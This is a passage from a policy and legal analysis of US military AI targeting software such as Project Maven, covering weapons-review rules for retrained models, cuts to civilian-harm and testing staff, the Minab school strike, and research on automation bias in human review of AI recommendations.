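The manager would have a weaker case in the Air Force, because its instruction covers modifications of weapons without requiring them to be substantial. The same retraining could therefore need a new legal opinion in the Air Force but arguably not in another service.

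If the drone also chooses its own targets, the senior officials may have to review it again. The Department of Defense says a changed weapon can fall outside its earlier approval because of differences in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures. Tires on tanks are a countermeasure, so if nobody expected them at the first review, there is a good argument that three of the Pentagon's most senior officials must approve the new version before development and again before fielding. That would be far too slow for an update that troops need by the next day, so everyone involved has a reason to decide that the original approval was broad enough to cover it.

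The services must test any changes made to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons after initial operational testing, even if nobody asks a lawyer to review them. These tests should reveal the problem with farm trucks, but only if the testers include such trucks.

#### If the model is in a decision-support system

If the same retrained model were used in Maven, it would draw a yellow box around each suspected tank for a person to check. If Maven isn't a weapon system, neither the senior review nor the testing rules in Directive 3000.09 would apply.

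Directive 5000.01 comes closer to covering AI software, because it requires both weapons and information systems to comply with the law of armed conflict. But the next sentence, which requires a lawyer to conduct the review, mentions only weapons and weapons systems. As written, the directive requires the software to comply but doesn't require a lawyer to check beforehand that it does.

Article 36 might have narrowed this gap if the United States had joined the treaty, because it covers means and methods of warfare as well as weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, a 2026 law journal article by Buchan, examines how the review obligation applies to AI. In its 2017 account, the Department of Defense acknowledged that its policy didn't specifically require reviews of new methods of warfare, though its lawyers advised on them where appropriate. Using software to produce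 hundreds of targets a day could be a new method of warfare even if the software isn't a weapon.

Some of this software, however, is arguably part of a weapon system. Directive 3000.09's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that use autonomy to find possible targets, point them out to operators and rank the ones selected. A map that displays boxes is still hard to call a weapon, but it is easier to apply the term to a platform that connects a sensor to a weapon as soon as someone approves the target. Palantir's representatives have said that their platform can do this.

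A service could voluntarily review decision-support software, and a command's lawyers can examine the command's procedures for using it. In 2017, combatant commanders had to have lawyers review their plans, policies and rules of engagement. Such a review could catch a bad procedure, such as allowing staff to approve a box without looking at the image. It is less likely to catch a change in the software's error rates unless someone gives the lawyers the new figures.

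The usual reason given for treating the two cases differently is that a person decides whether to attack each target Maven finds. This is a good reason when that person has time to examine the target. When they have only two minutes per target, a fourfold increase in false alarms could matter more in Maven than in a few dozen drones, because one update affects every command that uses the model.

Extending the existing review to Maven without changing its questions would not solve much, though. Software that displays targets would easily pass the three standard questions, and a review of the software in 2025 would not have corrected an old database entry for a school. For the review to be useful, lawyers would have to ask how often and where the software is wrong, and whether users can see how old the data is.

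### How the changes since 2025 could affect reviews

The removal of the Judge Advocates General affects weapons reviews more directly than advice on individual strikes, because reviewers act under their authority. In the Army, the review office works on the Judge Advocate General's behalf. A new Judge Advocate General could tell the office to treat retraining an AI system as a minor change, or could designate a different office to review a particular AI weapon. Either step would be lawful and could weaken reviews without a change to any directive. This is an inference from how the system works, and no successor is known to have taken either step.

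The effect could also be small. The Air Force's top legal post had no permanent occupant for about a year, but under the 2018 instruction the director of operations and international law already had the authority to review weapons, so reviews could continue.

The loss of experienced lawyers is partly documented. The Navy has fewer civilian legal staff than before, and the Pentagon general counsel's office, which coordinates the legal reviews of autonomous weapons, was losing its top international law specialist in late 2025. It is unclear how many of those who left had worked on weapons reviews. But in a small specialist office, two or three departures could leave nobody who remembers why an earlier opinion imposed a restriction.

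Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 called for the department to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. It also created a board that can waive requirements that do not come from statute. The requirement for weapons reviews comes from directives, so in principle the board could try to waive it. This is an inference from the strategy's wording, not evidence that the board has done so.

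The 30-day target probably matters more for decision-support software, because commercial language models are more likely to be used in Maven than in a missile. The department may not be required to conduct a weapons review of such software, but the target leaves less time for the voluntary checks and testing that might replace one.

Some of the demand for faster reviews is also unrelated to Hegseth. McKee and Colclough suggest letting lawyers in ordinary units write preliminary reviews, which higher-level lawyers would then approve. They also propose that the central office approve a base system while lawyers at a theater headquarters review later modifications, and that a streamlined board use AI to sort the requests. These are reasonable ways to handle reviews of things like tank tires, but they would give more of the work to lawyers who serve the commander waiting for the weapon and who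 may have reviewed very few weapons before. If fear has made lawyers in the field less willing to object, moving reviews to them would extend that reluctance to weapons reviews.

#### The test office

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut its staff from 94 to 46, saying some of its work was redundant. The office independently oversees the testing of major weapons. It doesn't conduct legal reviews, but its oversight affects the evidence available to the lawyers who do.

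Under Directive 3000.09, the office oversees the standards for realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including tests of later changes. It approves test plans for major programs and sets standards for collecting data once a weapon is in service. It also has some discretion over retesting, because the Department of Defense requires additional tests "as directed by" the office when an update gives a weapon a new way of operating.

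With half the staff, the office may direct fewer tests. It might not ask for a trial of the drone in farmland, and the lawyer would then see only the excellent results from the desert. The lawyer would still review the drone on time and under the same rule, but with worse evidence.

The services must still do their own testing, however closely the Pentagon's test office oversees a program. If they do it well, the lawyers may lose little evidence, though a service that wants a weapon has less reason than an independent office to look for the weapon's faults. The staff cut is documented, but its effect on the evidence in legal reviews is an inference.

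### The reply that little has changed

Defenders of the changes can point out that legal reviews are still required. In August 2026, the three relevant directives were on the official list and had not been amended since Hegseth took office. Even if Directive 3000.09 were repealed, the ordinary duty to review weapons would remain.

They can also point out that specialists in international law, not the Judge Advocates General personally, carry out most of the review work, and that some of these specialists are civilians whose careers don't depend on military promotions. Civilian and uniformed lawyers wrote the department's 2017 account together, and a civilian deputy general counsel approved it. A civilian in the Air Force's review office certified the service's 2018 instruction. Civilians like these often stay through several administrations.

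This is a good reason to think that weapons reviews continued after the top lawyers were dismissed. It is less convincing for AI updates, because the directives leave so much to judgment. An experienced civilian can insist on seeing new test results, but only after a program office has told the reviewers about the update.

It is not yet clear whether the services have skipped or shortened any legal reviews since 2025. The directives and Hegseth's orders record only what people were supposed to do, but an auditor could use the reviews themselves to find out what happened. The U.S. Air Force must keep permanent files of all its reviews, so the auditor could compare the dates of the legal opinions with the dates when weapons and updates entered service. For AI, the auditor would also need the program offices' records of updates, because the lawyers' files would not include updates that nobody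 sent them.

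## Whether software can do the work of the lost staff

The Center lost about three-quarters of its staff in 2025 while it was building software to do some of their work. After the Minab strike, CENTCOM changed Maven so that it could recheck the intelligence behind a target. If these tools work with few staff, the cuts may matter less than critics think.

### The Center's tools

One tool, a civilian environment layer for Maven, adds data about civilian life to the map that staff use for targeting. The Army's civil affairs troops, who deal with local populations, had already tried this in exercises. According to the Department of War, the Center turned their methods into a model that can support targeting, intelligence and planning. It sent a targeting specialist to work with two Army corps on a version NATO allies could use, and another adapted the model for the combatant commands. A defense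 official told The Intercept that the tool provided a "better layer of protection" for civilians.

The other is a prototype AI assistant. The Center loaded its knowledge base into AskSage, the Army's general AI platform, so that staff could analyze civilian data quickly during operations. It then tested a version inside Maven during the 2025 Scarlet Dragon exercise, run by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. The corps's civil affairs staff needed 97 percent less time to validate information about the civilian environment. Three other corps asked for improved versions.

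At that rate, ten hours of work would take 18 minutes. But the Department of War did not report whether the faster answers were as accurate, or whether they changed any simulated strike. It also did not give the original time, so the saving could be days or minutes. The Intercept described the assistant as speeding up civilian assessments, which sounds like a broader task than the one in the annual report.

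Such a large saving is plausible. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it, according to CSIS. The published result doesn't show whether the assistant took over only the gathering or some of the judging too. If it took over only the gathering, the staff could have judged the information as carefully as before. Otherwise, the time saved could include checks that people no longer made.

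### Changes to Maven after Minab

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven platform after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building is military or civilian. The military also uses more open-source information in targeting and has strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before authorizing a strike.

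These changes are well suited to catching an error like the one at Minab, because the software flags oddities without anyone having to suspect a problem first. But there are no public figures on how many wrong entries the new version has found or missed.

Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases on its own. If it flags a school that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) has recorded as a barracks, CENTCOM can drop the building from its own plans, but someone has to get the agency to change the record. Until then, another headquarters could use the same wrong entry.

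This limit makes sense because software that could rewrite the master record could spread its mistakes to every command, for example by relabeling a missile depot as a clinic because of a fake online listing. But the limit leaves people to carry corrections from one system to another, which is how the military lost the 2019 warning about the Minab school.

### The case for relying on software

The best argument for replacing the lost staff with software is that software can recheck every target each day until the strike. No recent civilian harm team was large enough to do that. Even the 16 people CENTCOM wanted to keep would have had only minutes per target on the first day of the war with Iran. There is also far more satellite imagery than any staff could review. In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review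 one day of the company's imagery.

Software can also check the files that look correct, which a busy red team would probably skip. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the Minab error because it can take in far more information than human-led systems. The staff never corrected the school's entry, which supports this argument.

Pentagon data reported by Bloomberg in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. Critics sometimes cite these figures, and Air Force Times repeated them in March 2026, but they are too old to show how well the current software performs. They also measure recognition of objects such as vehicles, which is a different task from noticing that a building has become a school.

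For mistakes that are visible in recent images or public listings, software is probably a better first check than a small team. It would be worth having even if the department rehired everyone. But checking every target also produces flags that people have to resolve.

As an illustration, suppose software rechecks 5,000 targets, of which 1 percent have the wrong label. It catches 90 percent of the wrong labels and mistakenly flags 5 percent of the correct ones:

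0.90 × 50 = 45 real errors, and 0.05 × 4,950 ≈ 248 false alarms

If each of the 293 flags takes half an hour to resolve, the work would take about 147 hours, or nearly a week for four people. That is far too much for a civilian harm team of one. Other analysts could help, but about five of every six flags would be false alarms, and people who keep finding nothing wrong may start to dismiss flags without looking. The department could set the software to raise fewer alarms, but it would then miss more schools.

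### How well people catch the software's mistakes

People still make the final decisions, so the value of these tools depends partly on how people respond to them. Researchers call excessive reliance on a machine "automation bias". It leads people to follow bad advice (errors of commission) and to miss problems because the machine did not flag them (errors of omission).

The most relevant experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young civilians from nine countries who had attended university. The cadets were tested in May 2025 and the civilians, on the same task, in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and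 could change their answer.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for civilians. Those rates include rounds when the AI was right. For rounds when it was wrong, the study's statistical model predicted that about 8 percent of cadets and 18 percent of civilians would follow it.

This is encouraging for the military and counts against the assumption that officers will approve whatever the screen shows. The cadets were also more willing to switch when they heard that the source of the advice had undergone extensive testing (8.5 percent, against 4.6 percent when testing was unfinished). That is sensible if the testing was good. It is less reassuring now that Hegseth has halved the office that oversees testing of major weapons, though that office's authority over software like Maven is less clear.

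Both groups also failed to switch when the AI was right, in about 45 percent of rounds. Kahn and colleagues classed this as aversion to algorithms, but acknowledged that some participants may instead have been confident in their first answer.

In the easier rounds, the cadets could see all the evidence they needed, and an officer reviewing the Minab file would not have had that advantage. The experiment also couldn't test errors of omission, which are the more relevant danger because, as far as is known, no warning appeared on the screen at Minab that the target was a school.

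Training may not be enough when the evidence is harder to interpret. NEJM Clinician describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. Some were given correct ChatGPT advice, and others were given advice in which the researchers had planted serious errors. Doctors with the correct advice scored 84.9 percent, and the others scored about 14 percentage points lower, according to the newsletter AI-Rx.

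The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the effect was larger. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82 percent to 46 percent among the most experienced radiologists and from 80 percent to 20 percent among the least experienced.

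A wrong answer can therefore be more dangerous after a long run of correct ones. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more of these errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the changes to Maven make bad labels rarer, officers may become less likely to catch those that remain, though the total number of mistakes could still fall.

Other research suggests that laboratory studies exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. It was much weaker or absent when specialists did tasks that matched their real work. Several of the studies that found the bias used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and have no stake in the answer. The radiologists are an exception, since reading mammograms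 is their job, though no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

Indifference doesn't fully explain why people miss AI mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports. Participants corrected fewer mistakes when a correction meant extra work, and bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People skeptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

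Approving a target on a list is usually less work than questioning it, so the finding about extra work may apply to a targeting cell too. Commands could make a challenge as easy to enter as an approval and choose some reviewers who distrust the software. They could also hide Maven's label until an analyst has written down what the building appears to be. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that review software for security flaws, cites research showing that people rely less on AI when they must decide before seeing its recommendation. Hiding the label for every target would use up some of the time that Maven saves, so commands might do it only for buildings near civilians.

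### Checks that share the same data

Reviewers who share the same intelligence also share its errors, and a simple example shows how much protection is lost. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets have the wrong label, and each of two reviewers would catch 80 percent of the errors. If their mistakes are independent, the expected number that both miss is:

10 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.4 targets

If the second reviewer looks at the same evidence in the same way and so makes the same mistakes, the two together miss:

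10 × 0.20 = 2 targets

If both reviewers consult only the database that contains the wrong labels, all ten targets will probably pass. That is five times as many, even though the command can truthfully report that two reviewers checked everything.

Something like this seems to have happened at Minab. In a July 2026 letter to Hegseth, Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator from Virginia, wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" after the 2019 warning. Kaine relied on public reporting, so his letter is not independent evidence of what happened.

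The same thing can happen with software. If the DIA record labels a school as a barracks and the no-strike list omits it, Maven's target display will show a barracks and its civilian layer will show no school. An AI assistant that summarizes both will probably repeat the error, and an officer could easily mistake this for confirmation from three sources. Beck and colleagues point to a similar problem in research that measures quality by how often reviewers agree. Reviewers who have all seen the same AI suggestion may all accept its mistakes.

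This makes the open-source data more important than most of the other changes to Maven. A business listing or a school's website is independent evidence because the people who wrote it have never seen the target file. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) reports that when DIA information is out of date, officers are supposed to check it against material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery. A new image is also independent evidence, but an analyst who sees it with the old label attached may interpret it to fit the label.

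A person who doubts a target folder can also call someone who knows the town, while software can look for more information only in the sources its operators have connected to it.

### The staff's tasks

#### Finding data about civilians

Software can do most of this work. It can search satellite images, maps and websites for schools and clinics across a whole country, and keep searching as they open and close. A single analyst with good tools may now cover more ground than CENTCOM's whole team did in 2024.

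Software misses information that nobody has put online or into a military database. A phone call to the Red Cross might have confirmed its reported visits to the migrants detained near Saada, but a search of public websites might not have found any record of the visits. Public data is also easy to fake, and an enemy that knows the software looks for clinics could invent one to protect a depot. People need to maintain contacts with groups like the Red Cross and judge which sources to trust.

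#### Challenging an identification

Software can greatly speed up this work. It can compare old and new images, look for facts that don't fit, and list other explanations for the same evidence. It works best for checking a proposed target when it uses different data from the system that nominated the target, and perhaps a different model too.

Someone still has to delay the strike until there is an answer. Maven's makers have so far used it to speed up targeting, and a detection can lead to an attack before anyone has questioned it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed. The commander on the ground called in an attack, which killed two men, and a third lost his arm. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected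 his claim.

The New Arab reported that, according to CNN's sources, repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence went unheeded before the Minab strike. The warnings were apparently about outdated data in general, not the school in particular. Automated flags could also go unheeded unless strikes are blocked until someone resolves them. That person should not report to the officer who wants the target approved, and should have enough standing to make unpopular decisions.

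#### Interviewing survivors

Interviewing survivors requires a person. Software can translate and transcribe a survivor's statement and compare it with strike records, but survivors have to trust whoever is asking, and they may have good reason not to trust the military that dropped the bomb.

For CENTCOM's first interview under the civilian harm program, the Center helped assess whether the person was a civilian, advised on how to question someone who has been through trauma, and put the command in touch with aid groups. In Yemen in 2025, the command's main obstacle was reaching people in hostile territory. Better software would help by connecting investigators to witnesses remotely, but the department would still need investigators.

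#### Investigating

Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents of civilian harm in Iran. Matching such reports with thousands of strikes is slow work for people but well suited to software, which could at least sort the reports by date and place and find the strikes that might explain them.

In a study commissioned by the Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization, also recommended using AI to analyze the data. It concluded that in large wars, the military may have to assess harm across an area instead of investigating each incident. Commanders could then estimate the total faster, but nobody could use a citywide total to identify which target record was wrong.

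Someone independent has to determine what went wrong, especially if the software may be partly to blame. Palantir and the Maven office know the system best, but both have a stake in the finding. The think tank RUSI considers Minab a human error that the civilian harm cuts probably made worse, and argues that commanders and analysts must answer for such mistakes whatever tools they used. Investigators also need permission to investigate, which software cannot give them. Officials told The Intercept that the Center's remaining staff were not allowed to investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike.

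#### Keeping lessons

Software is very good at retrieving recorded lessons. An officer who asks the Center's assistant about strikes near ports could get an answer in seconds, while searching the online library might take an afternoon. But the assistant can only repeat what people have put into it. Because the shared data platform has been canceled and few investigations are under way, its information may soon be out of date.

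Some of the missing lessons are about AI. Shabibi, working with Airwars and The Intercept, analyzed the use of Maven in Somalia, where it arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. That software was much cruder than today's. The military also still classifies how many of its strikes in Iraq and Syria used Maven's algorithms. If investigators recorded what the software displayed before each harmful strike, the department could learn which software errors people tend to miss. It could then test the next version of Maven on those errors before a command relied on it.
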